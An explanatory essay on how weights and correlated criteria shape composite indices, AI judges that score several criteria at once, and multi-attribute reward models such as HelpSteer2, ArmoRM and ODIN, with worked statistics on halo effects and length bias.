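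The Good Country Index, which scores 125 countries on what they contribute to the rest of the world, has the opposite problem. Its component for international peace and security correlates negatively with the other six. Peace has a seventh of the weight but less than 2% of the summed correlation ratios, and the program again reached the target only with a negative weight. That weight would have given peace its intended influence by taking points away from countries for being peaceful. This is possible because the correlation ratio measures the strength of a relationship but not its direction.

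Becker and colleagues recommend using the optimised weights to learn about an index rather than adopting them blindly. That seems right, since the search fits the weights to a pattern in the data rather than to anyone's view of what a point on each indicator is worth. Paruolo and colleagues suggest that index makers could publish each indicator's influence beside its weight, or keep conflicting parts of an index separate.

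### What the official guidance recommends

The usual reference for index makers is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It warns that equal weights can cause double counting when indicators are highly correlated. Index makers have often responded by keeping only indicators with low correlations or giving correlated ones less weight.

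The handbook is cautious about this response. Different measures of the same thing almost always correlate somewhat, so it advises setting a threshold above which a correlation counts as a sign of double counting, but doesn't name one. It also warns against adjusting weights just because indicators look redundant. In an index of countries' readiness for online business, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website correlated at 0.88 in 2003. The OECD leaves open whether the two indicators deserve less weight or measure separate aspects of adopting technology, and concludes that one has to examine the indicators' content as well as the statistics.

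Bouyssou, Marchant and colleagues, in *Evaluation and Decision Models*, defend correlated criteria more firmly. Their example is a Belgian student who wants a used sports car for racing and for driving in town. He compares the times cars take to cover a kilometre from a standstill and in fifth gear starting at 40 km/h. Cars with powerful engines tend to do well on both tests, but an Alfa 33 and a Mitsubishi Galant each took 30.2 seconds from a standstill, while in fifth gear the Alfa took 41.6 seconds and the Galant 36.9. A buyer who dropped the second test because of the correlation would miss this difference, which matters in traffic.

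The Joint Research Centre audits the Global Innovation Index, which ranks 139 economies on 78 indicators. Lagüera González, Ravanos and colleagues (2025) explain in *Joint Research Centre (JRC) statistical audit of the 2025 Global Innovation Index* that the index's weights have been either 0.5 or 1 since a joint decision in 2012. The weights serve only to balance how much variance the indicators explain, and don't express importance. The index also treats pairs of very highly correlated indicators as a single indicator.

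In 2025 the index dropped its indicator for e-participation, the use of online services to involve citizens in government. E-participation already made up 35% of another indicator in the same group, which measured government online services. If the group's four indicators were weighted equally, e-participation's effective weight within the group would have been about 34%. This overlap could be found from the definition of the online services indicator, without calculating a correlation.

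The statistical checks can also encourage double counting, because removing every indicator that doesn't move with the rest would leave an index with many measures of the same thing. Lagüera González and colleagues flagged foreign investment inflows and growth in labour productivity because each explained less than 9% of the variation in its group's scores. An indicator that hardly correlates with the others is unlikely to count the same quality twice, and may be the only one that measures something different. A new indicator for the share of young people correlates at −0.76 with the whole index and favours African countries that do poorly on many other indicators. The auditors acknowledge its conceptual importance and ask the makers to consider carefully whether to keep it.

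### The case for not worrying about weights

Psychologists who study prediction have a strong argument that all this effort is unnecessary. Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, considered a weighted sum that predicts an outcome, such as a student's later grades, from several standardised measurements. If the best weight for a measurement is β and one uses 0.5 instead, the prediction loses (β − 0.5)² of the outcome's variance. For uncorrelated measurements one can simply add up these losses. If the best weights are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75, the average loss is 1/48 per measurement, or about 2%. (Wainer gives half that figure, because his integral leaves out the probability density.)

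Equal weights can also predict better for new people than weights estimated from data, which partly fit the accidents of the sample, including a few extreme cases. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compares the two approaches in several studies. In one, an equally weighted combination of test scores, college grades and college selectivity correlated at 0.48 with teachers' later ratings of graduate students. The correlation was 0.38 for estimated weights applied to new cases and 0.19 for the admissions committee's judgments. Equal weights also did slightly better at predicting first-year grades (0.60 against 0.57), but clearly worse at separating neurotic from psychotic patients (0.34 against 0.46).

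The reason is that different weighted sums of the same measurements tend to agree. If X and Y are equally spread and have a correlation of r, the correlation between X + 2Y and 2X + Y is

(4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r)

If one sum gives Y twice the weight of X and another does the reverse, the two sums correlate at 0.80 when X and Y are uncorrelated, the figure Dawes gives. The correlation between the sums rises to 0.96 when X and Y correlate at r = 0.7, drops to 0.50 at r = −0.5, and is zero at r = −0.8. Close agreement between the sums therefore depends on knowing the direction of each measurement, so that a higher score always predicts a better outcome, and on the measurements not correlating negatively.

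The 2009 Human Development Index meets these conditions easily. If its indicators all had equal spreads and every pair correlated at the average of 0.74, the published weights and equal weights would produce scores that correlate at more than 0.99. The same calculation for the university ranking, whose average correlation is 0.24, gives 0.92. On this view, the development index does double count, but this does not harm its ranking, and critics who argue about whether enrolment deserves 11% or 25% are wasting their time. This view is hard to dispute for anyone who only wants to know roughly which countries are more developed.

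But Wainer limits his advice to people who are "interested solely in prediction". They can test their weights against an outcome, such as grades or a diagnosis, and two sets of weights that predict it equally well are equally good for that purpose. The Human Development Index has no such outcome. Its weights are part of how it defines development, so no later observation could show that a year of life was worth more schooling than the index allowed. Two sets of weights can rank today's countries almost identically and still lead to different conclusions about whether a government should spend its next million on clinics or schools.

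Dawes describes a decision of this kind. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new type of bullet, and the dispute continued until two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve. The policymakers wanted a high chance of stopping an attacker from shooting back, a low chance of serious injury and a low risk to bystanders. Ballistics experts rated the bullets on all three. Because the policymakers couldn't agree on weights, Hammond and Adelman suggested equal ones.

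The ratings for injury and for risk to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, since both depend on how deeply a bullet penetrates. Avoiding harm therefore had about two thirds of the weight and stopping power one third. People may have wanted this, since injury to a suspect and injury to a bystander are separate concerns. But someone who thought stopping power and avoiding harm should count equally would have needed different weights. The accuracy of equal weights in predicting grades is not evidence for either view.

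The chosen bullet was better than the old one on all three criteria, so the city would have gained whatever the weights. The weights mattered for the choice among the best candidates. Dawes notes that all but eight bullets were inferior to some other bullet on both stopping power and harm. Among those eight, a bullet with more stopping power than another also had to be more harmful, or it would have beaten the other on both. Stopping power and low harm were thus negatively related among the eight, so different weights could lead to different choices.

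## AI judges that score several criteria at once

An AI judge is a language model that scores answers from people or other models. It often gets a list of criteria without weights and then gives an overall verdict, much as NIH's reviewers did, whereas the makers of an index choose its weights. Researchers can run experiments on AI judges that wouldn't be practical with people, because a judge can score thousands of answers in a day and can score the same answer again under new instructions without remembering its earlier marks.

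### Five criteria on Arena-Hard Auto

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, studied Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models. The judge compares a model's answer with one from an early version of GPT-4 on a five-step scale, from much worse to much better. Feuer and colleagues asked for six comparisons in a single reply, five on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and one overall. The four judges, all now old models, were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5-Turbo, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B. In the basic setting they rated 11 models, from a later GPT-4 down to OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022.

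The prompt tells judges not to mix the criteria, but its definitions overlap. Correctness includes following all of the user's instructions, and conciseness includes leaving out whatever the user asked to omit. An answer that ignores a request to omit something can therefore lose on both criteria.

### Statistics for telling criteria apart

Feuer and colleagues used several statistics from psychological testing. Cronbach's alpha measures the internal consistency of a set of n items:

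α = n/(n − 1) × (1 − sum of the items' variances / variance of their total)

They calculated alpha separately for each criterion, treating the prompts as items. A high alpha for style means that models with good style on some prompts tend to have it on others too. Correctness, completeness and style all had alphas of about 0.90 or more.

With 500 prompts, a high alpha is almost automatic. By the reliability formula from the writing test, an average correlation of 0.018 between prompts is enough for an alpha of 0.90. Alpha also rises when the things being scored differ a lot in quality, as GPT-4 and OPT-125M do.

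Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows how little one can learn about a judge from such a figure. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short science answers against ten-point checklists. Its marks gave 0.522 on the version of alpha for yes-or-no marks, and error-free marks for the same answers gave 0.523. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.7%, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how widely the answers varied. Zhu grants that this problem doesn't affect Feuer and colleagues' comparison, because they tested their judges on the same benchmark. But a judge whose errors cluster can still get a higher alpha than a more accurate one.

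The heterotrait-monotrait ratio is a test of discriminant validity. For two criteria A and B it is

HTMT = r(A,B) / √(r(A,A) × r(B,B))

Here r(A,B) is the average correlation between scores on A for one prompt and scores on B for another, and r(A,A) and r(B,B) are the same average within a single criterion. A ratio of 1 means that a model's style score on one prompt predicts its correctness score on another as well as scores on each criterion predict scores on the same criterion across prompts. Researchers usually want a ratio below 0.85. The calculation uses absolute correlations, so chance keeps the ratio well above zero when there are few models. Two unrelated sets of 11 numbers have an average absolute correlation of about 0.26.

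The cross-loading ratio comes from factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying quantities, or factors, behind many scores. A loading is how strongly a score depends on a factor. The ratio is a criterion's loading on its own factor divided by its largest loading on any other factor, so a ratio of 1 means no separation. Feuer and colleagues treat a ratio of 2 as a sign of strong separation.

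They combine these statistics in an index of validity. Half of the index comes from alpha and half from the two measures of separation, with a deduction for missing scores. A criterion can therefore get 0.5 out of 1 even if judges can't distinguish it from the others at all.

Schematic adherence measures how far the criterion scores explain the overall verdict. One fits the equation

verdict = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₅x₅ + error

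and calculates the share of the variance in the verdicts that the five scores account for. A second version adds squares and products of the scores, to allow for curves and interactions, and the higher of the two shares counts. This is the same kind of analysis that Eblen and colleagues applied to grant reviewers.

### Better models or confused judges

Feuer and colleagues report rank correlations above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria, averaged over the four judges. They conclude that the judges could not meaningfully distinguish the criteria. That conclusion would follow if the correlations were calculated across individual answers. If they were calculated across models' average scores, the scores could instead correlate because better models are better at almost everything.

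Averaging over hundreds of prompts makes this effect very strong. Suppose two criteria are unrelated within any one model's answers, but 10% of the variance in each comes from differences between models, and the models that are good at one are equally good at the other. Scores for single answers then correlate at only 0.1. Averaging over 500 prompts divides the other 90% of the variance by 500, so the models' averages correlate at 0.98, and even a judge that separates the two criteria perfectly would appear to confuse them.

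Feuer and colleagues don't say which correlations they calculated, but an earlier study of the same benchmark suggests that they correlated scores across models. That study, *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024), used the same five criteria and nearly the same prompt. It correlated each criterion with the overall score across models, averaging the results over four judges. It also ran a factor analysis of 12,000 individual judgements by GPT-4o and found three factors, which it named quality, accuracy and brevity. Together they explained about 64% of the variance.

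| Criterion | Correlation with overall score, across models | Loading on quality, single judgements | Share of variance explained by the three factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 | 0.81 | 87% |
| Completeness | 0.963 | 0.84 | 93% |
| Correctness | 0.881 | 0.81 | over 99% |
| Safety | 0.727 | 0.10 | 4% |
| Conciseness | 0.114 | −0.10 | 37% |

Models with a good overall score tended to have a good safety score, but in single judgements the safety score was almost unrelated to the scores on the other criteria.

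The correlations between the criteria can be estimated from their loadings on all three factors. In single judgements, correctness, completeness and style correlate with one another at 0.81 to 0.90, while the other seven pairs lie between −0.29 and 0.18. The reported correlations above 0.93 for most pairs are therefore very unlikely to describe single answers, unless the later judges distinguished the criteria far less well than GPT-4o did.

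Correctness, completeness and style still overlap substantially. If all five criteria had the same spread and an evaluator added them up, these three would account for 81% of the variance in the total, safety for 15% and conciseness for 4%, although each criterion has a stated weight of 20%. Conciseness contributes so little because it correlates negatively with completeness and style.

Even these figures don't show how much of the overlap comes from the judge. The 12,000 judgements still mix answers from strong and weak models, and a weak model's answer may well be wrong, incomplete and badly written all at once. Removing this effect would require calculating the correlations separately for each model, and preferably comparing several answers to the same prompt.

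### Verdicts that the scores don't explain

The five scores left 26% of the variance in the verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, the lowest share, and 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B without written reasoning, the highest. The share was 45% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and about 60% for QwQ-32B. Asking for reasoning reduced it to 52% for QwQ-32B and 71% for DeepSeek.

The unexplained variance seems to contradict the high correlations. If the five scores are nearly interchangeable and the verdict summarizes them, any one score should predict the verdict well. The level of analysis again explains part of the discrepancy, because the unexplained variance concerns single judgements, where the scores seem to be much less interchangeable than the models' averages.

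The same regression explains 99.8% of the variance in the benchmark's final rankings. The benchmark converts the verdicts into wins and losses and fits a single strength to each model, and Feuer and colleagues blame this Elo-style rating for hiding the uncertainty. It may do so, but averaging over 500 prompts would remove most of the noise anyway. The 99.8% also means little if the regression has one data point per model, as seems likely. With 11 models, five columns of random numbers would explain half of the variance on average, and the version of the regression with squares and products has enough terms to fit any ranking perfectly.

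Interchangeable scores can fail to explain a verdict even when both come from the same answers. Five thermometers on one wall agree closely and still don't predict the humidity. For k equally spread scores that correlate at r with one another and at c with the verdict, the share explained is

R² = kc² / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If five scores correlate at 0.93 with one another and at 0.3 with the overall verdict, together they explain 9.5% of the verdict's variance, compared with 9% for one score alone. The scores explained about the same share for DeepSeek without reasoning. High correlations between criteria therefore don't guarantee that the overall verdict depends on what they share.

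A low share doesn't prove that a judge ignored the rubric either. The prompt asks judges to consider how much each criterion matters for the particular task, but the regression uses the same weights for every task. Suppose correctness and style are uncorrelated, and the verdict exactly follows correctness on half of the tasks and style on the other half. This judge does what the prompt asks, but the best fixed weights explain only 50% of the variance in its verdicts. If the two criteria correlated at 0.93, the same shifting weights would leave less than 4% unexplained. Shifting weights can therefore account for a low share only if the judge distinguishes between the criteria.

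Missing scores also account for some of the unexplained variance. Feuer and colleagues couldn't extract 13% to 17% of DeepSeek's criterion scores in the runs without reasoning, and recorded ties instead. The rate was 0.06% for GPT-4o-mini, which had the lowest unexplained variance. But QwQ-32B's rate was about 1% to 5% without reasoning, and 60% of its variance was still unexplained, so missing scores can't account for all of it.

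### Halo in twelve essay graders

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, examined scores for single essays, so averaging over many prompts can't have inflated the correlations. He registered his hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data. Twelve AI judges from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam and 1,400 English essays from a 2012 automated-scoring competition. Each judge scored every Brazilian essay three times, giving five separate marks in a single reply each time.

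The five marks from a single judge correlated at 0.48 to 0.79 on average but, as with Thorndike's ratings, such figures alone don't prove halo. Sunkavalli therefore measured residual halo, the correlation that remains after a statistical model has removed the quality of the essay and the severity of the judge. Leaving out a term for repeated scorings, the model is

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − α − δ − τₖ

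The left side compares the chance of a mark at level k with the chance of a mark one level lower. θ is the essay's quality, α is the judge's severity, δ is the criterion's difficulty, and τₖ is the difficulty of reaching level k. The residual is the actual mark minus the mark the model predicts. If a judge marks an essay unexpectedly high on both grammar and argument, the two residuals move together. Residual halo is the average correlation between residuals over the ten pairs of criteria.

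This measure, like the separate marking in Western Australia, misses any bias that all the judges share, because the model counts that bias as part of the essay's quality.

Residual halo on the Brazilian essays averaged 0.264 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. The newest Claude models in the study, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, had 0.20 and 0.22. Newer versions didn't always have less halo. Llama 4 Maverick had 0.16, compared with 0.38 for Llama 3.3, but Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had 0.49, about twice as much as Nova Lite.

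### A comparison with people that reversed

Sunkavalli had planned to compare the judges with trained human raters and to count a difference of more than 0.10 as extra halo. The human baseline was 0.148, and the difference exceeded that threshold by only 0.016. But the human baseline came from different essays, written in English and scored on different criteria. It also averaged two quite different groups, one with residual halo between 0.00 and 0.07 and one with 0.26.

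Sunkavalli then had the judges score the same English essays on the same criteria as the human raters, and fitted one model to all the scores. On one set of essays, the judges' median halo was 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On the other set, it was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. No judge exceeded the higher human figure on either set. Sunkavalli commissioned this check only after he knew the result of the planned analysis, and he considers the question unresolved.

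The human raters' figures rose sharply between the two analyses, although their marks were the same. The composition of the panel can explain much of this. Suppose a rater's errors on five criteria correlate at 0.5 because of a general impression of the essay. In a panel of two such raters, the model counts half of each rater's impression as essay quality, and the residuals correlate at 0.29. In a panel of 13, one rater hardly affects the estimate of quality, so the residuals correlate at 0.48.

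The joint analysis may also be biased against the human raters. Eleven of its 13 raters were AI judges, so their scores largely determined the estimate of each essay's quality. If the human raters noticed a strength that the AI judges missed, their marks would be higher than expected on several criteria, and the model would count this as human halo. A fairer test would estimate quality from a separate group of human raters, or give human and AI raters equal influence on the estimate.

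### One call per criterion

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) distinguishes joint evaluation, in which a judge scores all the criteria in one pass, from isolation evaluation, in which it scores each criterion in a separate call. Rubric interference occurs when the verdict on a criterion depends on which other criteria accompany it. Separate calls prevent this because the judge sees only one criterion at a time, but they don't ensure that it measures the right thing. A judge could base every verdict on its overall impression and still show no interference.

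Sunkavalli tested scoring each criterion in a separate call, using six of the cheaper judges on 125 of the Brazilian essays. Residual halo fell for five of the six judges, and the median fell from 0.31 to 0.16. He labels the test exploratory because it was not part of the registered plan. If the errors on the five criteria keep the same spread, the variance of their sum falls from 11.2 to 8.2 times that of a single error. It would be 5 times if the errors were independent, so separate calls remove about half of the excess variance.

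In Lai and colleagues' study, separate human markers reduced the correlations by only about a fifth, but those correlations partly reflected real differences in writing ability, which residual halo leaves out. This halving therefore doesn't show that separate calls work better than separate human markers.

Feuer and colleagues also scored correctness, conciseness and style separately. The scores changed dramatically but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same, so they concluded that scoring everything at once had not caused the problems they found. The stable ranking is weak evidence for this. If a judge happens to favor one answer and gives it high scores on every criterion, the average over 500 prompts hardly changes, so this halo effect could fall by half without changing the order of the models.

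The two results are therefore compatible, and how much separate calls matter depends on how the scores are used. Someone ranking models on a large benchmark may gain little from them. But when a student submits a single essay to find out whether to work on grammar or argument, the judge's general impression can't average out over other essays.

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) had already made one call per criterion the default in its open-source scoring software, citing earlier work on judges that confuse criteria. A later study by the same researchers, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), compared both methods on much newer models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each judge gave 5,003 verdicts on single criteria, for texts from seven public benchmarks with human labels. The researchers divided the data into nine sets, giving 27 comparisons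 across the three judges.

Accuracy differed significantly between the methods in four of the 27 comparisons. It was the same to within five percentage points in 16 others, and the remaining seven were inconclusive. Reading the whole rubric at once raised accuracy by about six points each for Luna and Gemini on essays by learners of English. It lowered Luna's accuracy by 5.3 points on long answers to everyday questions and Gemini's by 4.5 points on chatbot replies.

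Although the methods were similarly accurate, switching between them changed 24% of Luna's verdicts, 12% of Gemini's and 23% of DeepSeek's. Repeating the whole-rubric run on a sample changed 14%, 7% and 12%, respectively. The eight days between the main runs may explain part of the difference. Separate calls required 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, because much of the cost comes from the reasoning that judges write for each criterion under either method.

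The study measures how well AI judges agree with human labels, not how much halo they show. In the labels for the chatbot replies, correctness correlates at 0.94 with overall helpfulness. If part of that correlation comes from halo in the human labels, an AI judge that separates the two qualities will look less accurate than one that confuses them.

The learner essays may be an example. When Luna read all six criteria together, its accuracy rose from 13% to 31% on syntax, from 12% to 26% on vocabulary and from 8% to 19% on phraseology, but fell from 45% to 33% on cohesion. Luna had been too harsh overall. If it had not been too harsh on cohesion, marks moving towards one another could produce this pattern. Other changes in how Luna used the scale could also produce it, and the correlations between its marks would help to distinguish these explanations.

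Rao and Callison-Burch also found that AI judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels on all seven sets with graded criteria, including the learner essays. In that situation, Sunkavalli's joint model could misclassify a human rater's judgement as halo.

### Changing one quality at a time

Researchers can also test for confusion between criteria by changing one quality of an answer and keeping the rest the same, much as Nisbett and Wilson kept the same instructor. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) describes 18 kinds of edits, each aimed at a particular quality and checked by human annotators. The edits revealed confusion between criteria even in GPT-4, one of the strongest models at the time.

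In a 2024 study, Feuer and colleagues applied one type of edit at a time to every answer from their top-scoring model and measured how much its overall score fell. The score fell by 96% when they made the answers sarcastic and by 63% when they made them as short as possible. It fell by 13% when they changed one important fact in each answer and by 8% when they made the wording repetitive and bland.

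These losses can't be read as effective weights because the edits differ too much in size. The sarcastic version changes the tone of nearly every sentence, while in the published example of a factual error, the researchers changed one line of a long answer so that it recommended formatting data inconsistently. A judge could give accuracy more weight than tone and still penalise the sarcastic version more heavily. The experiment does show that a serious mistake can lower the score only slightly if the rest of the answer stays polished.

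One can also build a test set in which the qualities don't go together. *Autorubric* introduces CHARM-100, which contains 100 artificial chatbot conversations, some of them factually wrong but naturally written. Gemini 3 Flash matched the label for factual accuracy in 87% of cases but recognised only 14% of the answers labelled too long.

A judge that keeps criteria apart may still fail to measure one of them. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, asked seven judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. The judges kept their verdict 94.5% of the time when an edit left the correct verdict unchanged, but changed it only 31.9% of the time when an edit should have changed it. They were better at noticing when an edit extended a claim to more cases, such as from one river basin to all of them, than when it made the claim more confident, such as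 from "may improve" to "substantially and consistently improves".

Scores from such an unresponsive judge would correlate weakly with the other scores, so the criterion could pass a test of discriminant validity without measuring a separate quality. The safety scores GPT-4o gave on Arena-Hard Auto were nearly independent of the other four criteria. They may have measured a separate quality, or the prompts may have given the models few chances to be unsafe. Feuer and colleagues found that most models had almost the same safety score.

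## Reward models built from separate attributes

Developers also use scores of this kind to train language models. Asking people to rate every answer during training would be too slow, so developers use a reward model trained to predict people's ratings. The language model then learns to write answers with higher predicted ratings. If the reward counts one quality twice, that quality gets twice the weight in training.

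Most reward models learn from pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the one a person preferred. The Bradley–Terry model turns the rewards r(A) and r(B) into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

The reward model gives each answer a single number, with no explanation. If people often preferred the longer answer, the model may learn to reward length, and nobody can tell that from the number. Some developers therefore train a model to predict several ratings, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and then combine them. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) give the example of a reward that is 40% helpfulness and 60% length. A developer who can see those parts can remove the one for length.

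### The HelpSteer2 ratings

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia, contains such ratings for two answers to each of 10,681 prompts. Most of the answers came from Nvidia's own models. About 1,000 people in the United States did the rating, and at least three of them scored each answer from 0 to 4 on five attributes. The researchers kept the three sets of ratings that agreed most for each answer, and removed about 10% of the answers because the raters still disagreed too much about helpfulness.

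The attributes' definitions overlap. The guidelines describe helpfulness as an "overall quality rating", so it resembles the on-balance judgement in the Western Australian writing test. Correctness includes completeness and doing what the prompt asked, so an answer that skips half of the task scores lower on both helpfulness and correctness. Coherence includes a check for repetition, and repetition also makes an answer more verbose.

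| Attribute | Standard deviation | Correlation with helpfulness | Agreement between raters | Weight in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1.27 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Correctness | 1.27 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Coherence | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Complexity | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.43 | none |
| Verbosity | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.55 | none |

The correlation between helpfulness and correctness was lower, at 0.85, in an earlier version of the dataset. Wang, Dong and colleagues suggest that it rose because newer models nearly always write coherently, so how helpful an answer is now depends on its factual accuracy. The earlier version also had only one rater per answer, and averaging over several raters removes noise that would weaken a correlation.

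The average helpfulness and correctness scores correlate at 0.94, which hints at a halo effect. If one rater's scores have a reliability of 0.79, the average of three raters' scores has a reliability of about 0.92. If rating errors on the two attributes were independent, the averages couldn't correlate at more than 0.92, even if helpfulness and correctness were the same thing. Raters who underrate an answer's helpfulness therefore probably tend to underrate its correctness too, because of a general impression of the answer or because the definitions cover some of the same faults.

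A response can still get different scores for the two attributes. In one of the guidelines' examples, the user asks for a yes or no answer on whether a paragraph contains religious comments. The answer "No" gets 4 for both attributes. A full sentence with the same content gets 4 for correctness but 3 for helpfulness, presumably because the user asked for one word. Such cases are uncommon, since correctness predicts 89% of the variance in helpfulness.

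### How much the pair counts

To train models with these ratings, Wang, Dong and colleagues combined the predictions for three attributes:

reward = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

The weights were chosen to best separate good answers from worse ones on RewardBench, a test of reward models, so they don't reflect anyone's view of how much correctness is worth. In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn that searching for weights on a benchmark also risks leaking test data into the model the benchmark is meant to test.

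Helpfulness and correctness have 76% of the stated weight, and coherence has the other 24%. Calculating their shares of the variance in the reward also requires the correlation between correctness and coherence, which the paper doesn't report. Given the other two correlations, this one must be between 0.18 and 0.76. At the midpoint of 0.47, helpfulness and correctness together account for 91% of the variance, and coherence accounts for about 9%. The combined share of helpfulness and correctness is 93% if the correlation is 0.18 and 89% if it is 0.76.

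The main reason for this is the narrow spread of the coherence scores, not correlation. Nearly all the answers were coherent, so these scores varied only half as much as those for the other two attributes. If all three attributes had the same spread, the pair's share would be about 82%.

The weighted sum of helpfulness and correctness correlates at 0.99 with correctness alone, so the helpfulness rating adds weight but very little information. Without it, correctness would supply 84% of the variance and coherence 16%. These figures all come from the human ratings. The reward model's predictions may correlate more strongly, because the model calculates them from the same internal features.

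A large weight on correctness also didn't guarantee more truthful answers. When Wang, Dong and colleagues trained a model with this reward, its score on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, fell from 0.60 to 0.56. They suspect that the training prompts contained too few multiple-choice questions.

### Subtracting verbosity

ArmoRM, a reward model by Wang, Xiong and colleagues, predicts 19 attributes from eight datasets. A small network called a gate sets the attributes' weights based on the prompt, so safety can count for more when a request is dangerous than when it is a maths problem. The weights are never negative and add up to 1.

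Most of the 19 attributes were highly correlated with verbosity, so any such weighted sum would have favoured long answers. To prevent this, Wang, Xiong and colleagues adjust each attribute before weighting it:

rᵢ′ = rᵢ − λᵢv

Here rᵢ is the predicted score on attribute i, v is the predicted verbosity, and λᵢ is chosen so that rᵢ′ and v have a correlation of zero across a reference dataset. For the ordinary correlation coefficient, λᵢ is Cov(rᵢ, v)/Var(v), the slope of a line that predicts the attribute from verbosity. ArmoRM uses the correlation between ranks instead. If gᵢ is the weight from the gate, the final reward is

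R = Σ gᵢrᵢ − (Σ gᵢλᵢ)v

This amounts to a negative weight on verbosity, which is easier to defend than a negative weight on safeguards in a country index. Few people want an answer to be wordy for its own sake, whereas the index is supposed to encourage safeguards.

The subtraction does little about overlap between the other attributes. If helpfulness and correctness correlate at 0.94 with each other and each correlates at 0.5 with verbosity, they correlate at 0.92 after the subtraction. A reward that includes both would still count much of the same quality twice.

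The correction also depends on the reference dataset. Suppose an attribute and verbosity are equally spread and have a correlation of 0.5 in the reference dataset, so λ is 0.5. If their correlation in another dataset is only 0.06, as it is for helpfulness and verbosity in HelpSteer2, the adjusted attribute has a correlation of −0.40 with verbosity. The reward then penalises longer responses, although it was meant to be unaffected by length.

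ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for a Bradley–Terry model of the same size and 89.3 for Nvidia's model, which is more than 40 times as large. These scores don't show how much the subtraction helped, because ArmoRM also had the 19 attributes and the gate.

Later work has used and examined ArmoRM without settling whether length still influences its scores. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) trains models on equally weighted pairs of ArmoRM's first-stage outputs, which apparently come from before the subtraction. *reward-lens* (2026) measures the layer at which a model's preference for one answer reaches half its final strength, in both ArmoRM and a single-score model. The single-score model reached this point about 90% of the way through its layers for every quality tested, while ArmoRM reached it earlier on average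 and at much more varied points, so the two models evidently process answers differently.

### A separate output for length

A fixed penalty for length has another weakness, which Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, point out. As the language model learns, its answers change, and so does the relationship between their length and their reward. They instead built the separation into the reward model, which has two output heads (final layers that each produce a number). One number, q, is for quality, and the other, l, is for length. The sum q + l has to predict which answer people preferred. At the same time, training minimises

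|ρ(q, L)| − ρ(l, L)

where L is the number of tokens in the answer and ρ is the correlation within a training batch. The first part pushes the correlation between quality and length towards zero, and the second makes the length head follow length as closely as possible. A further penalty keeps the two heads' weights at right angles, so that they use different features. When the reward model is finished, the developers discard the length head and train the language model on q alone.

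The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.45 to −0.03. Accuracy in predicting people's preferences barely changed, from 70.1% to 69.2%. Chen, Zhu and colleagues then trained language models with each reward and compared their answers at similar lengths, because GPT-4 was the judge and tends to favour longer answers. Models trained with ODIN did better at nearly all lengths. Eight college students also preferred the ODIN models' answers to those of models trained with an ordinary reward and a length penalty.

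ODIN favoured longer answers more often than people did, even though its reward didn't correlate with length. In the test data, people preferred the longer answer in 66% of pairs. ODIN agreed with them in 82% of these pairs, but in only 45% of the pairs where they preferred the shorter answer. It therefore chose the longer answer in about 73% of all pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary reward model.

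This is possible because the correlation pools answers to different prompts. If a reward model favours the longer of two answers to the same prompt, but prompts that need long answers tend to get lower rewards, the two tendencies can cancel out in the correlation. A language model doesn't choose its prompts, so the relationship between length and reward within each prompt is what influences the length of its answers. Calculating the correlation separately for each prompt would be a more relevant test.

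ODIN also deals with only one unwanted feature, which the developer has to identify and measure in advance. Slides from Google DeepMind describe a later method, which adds altered examples to the training data, as more general because it isn't limited to a single known feature such as length.

### The part of length that matters

Some of the correlation with length is legitimate. An answer that covers all four parts of a question is usually longer than one that covers two, and people are right to prefer it. Reducing the correlation to zero means treating this preference as a bias too.

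Suppose the true quality of answers correlates at 0.3 with length because complete answers tend to be longer. A perfect reward would have the same correlation with length. Subtracting verbosity until that correlation disappears would lower the reward's correlation with true quality from 1 to 0.95.

The subtraction improves a biased reward model only if the model adds more than about 0.37 standard deviations of undeserved reward for each standard deviation of length. If it adds 0.2, the subtraction lowers its correlation with true quality from 0.98 to 0.95. If it adds 0.6, the subtraction raises that correlation from 0.90 to 0.95. In all these cases, the reward's correlation with length should be 0.3, not zero, but finding that target requires an estimate of how much people would reward length if they judged carefully.

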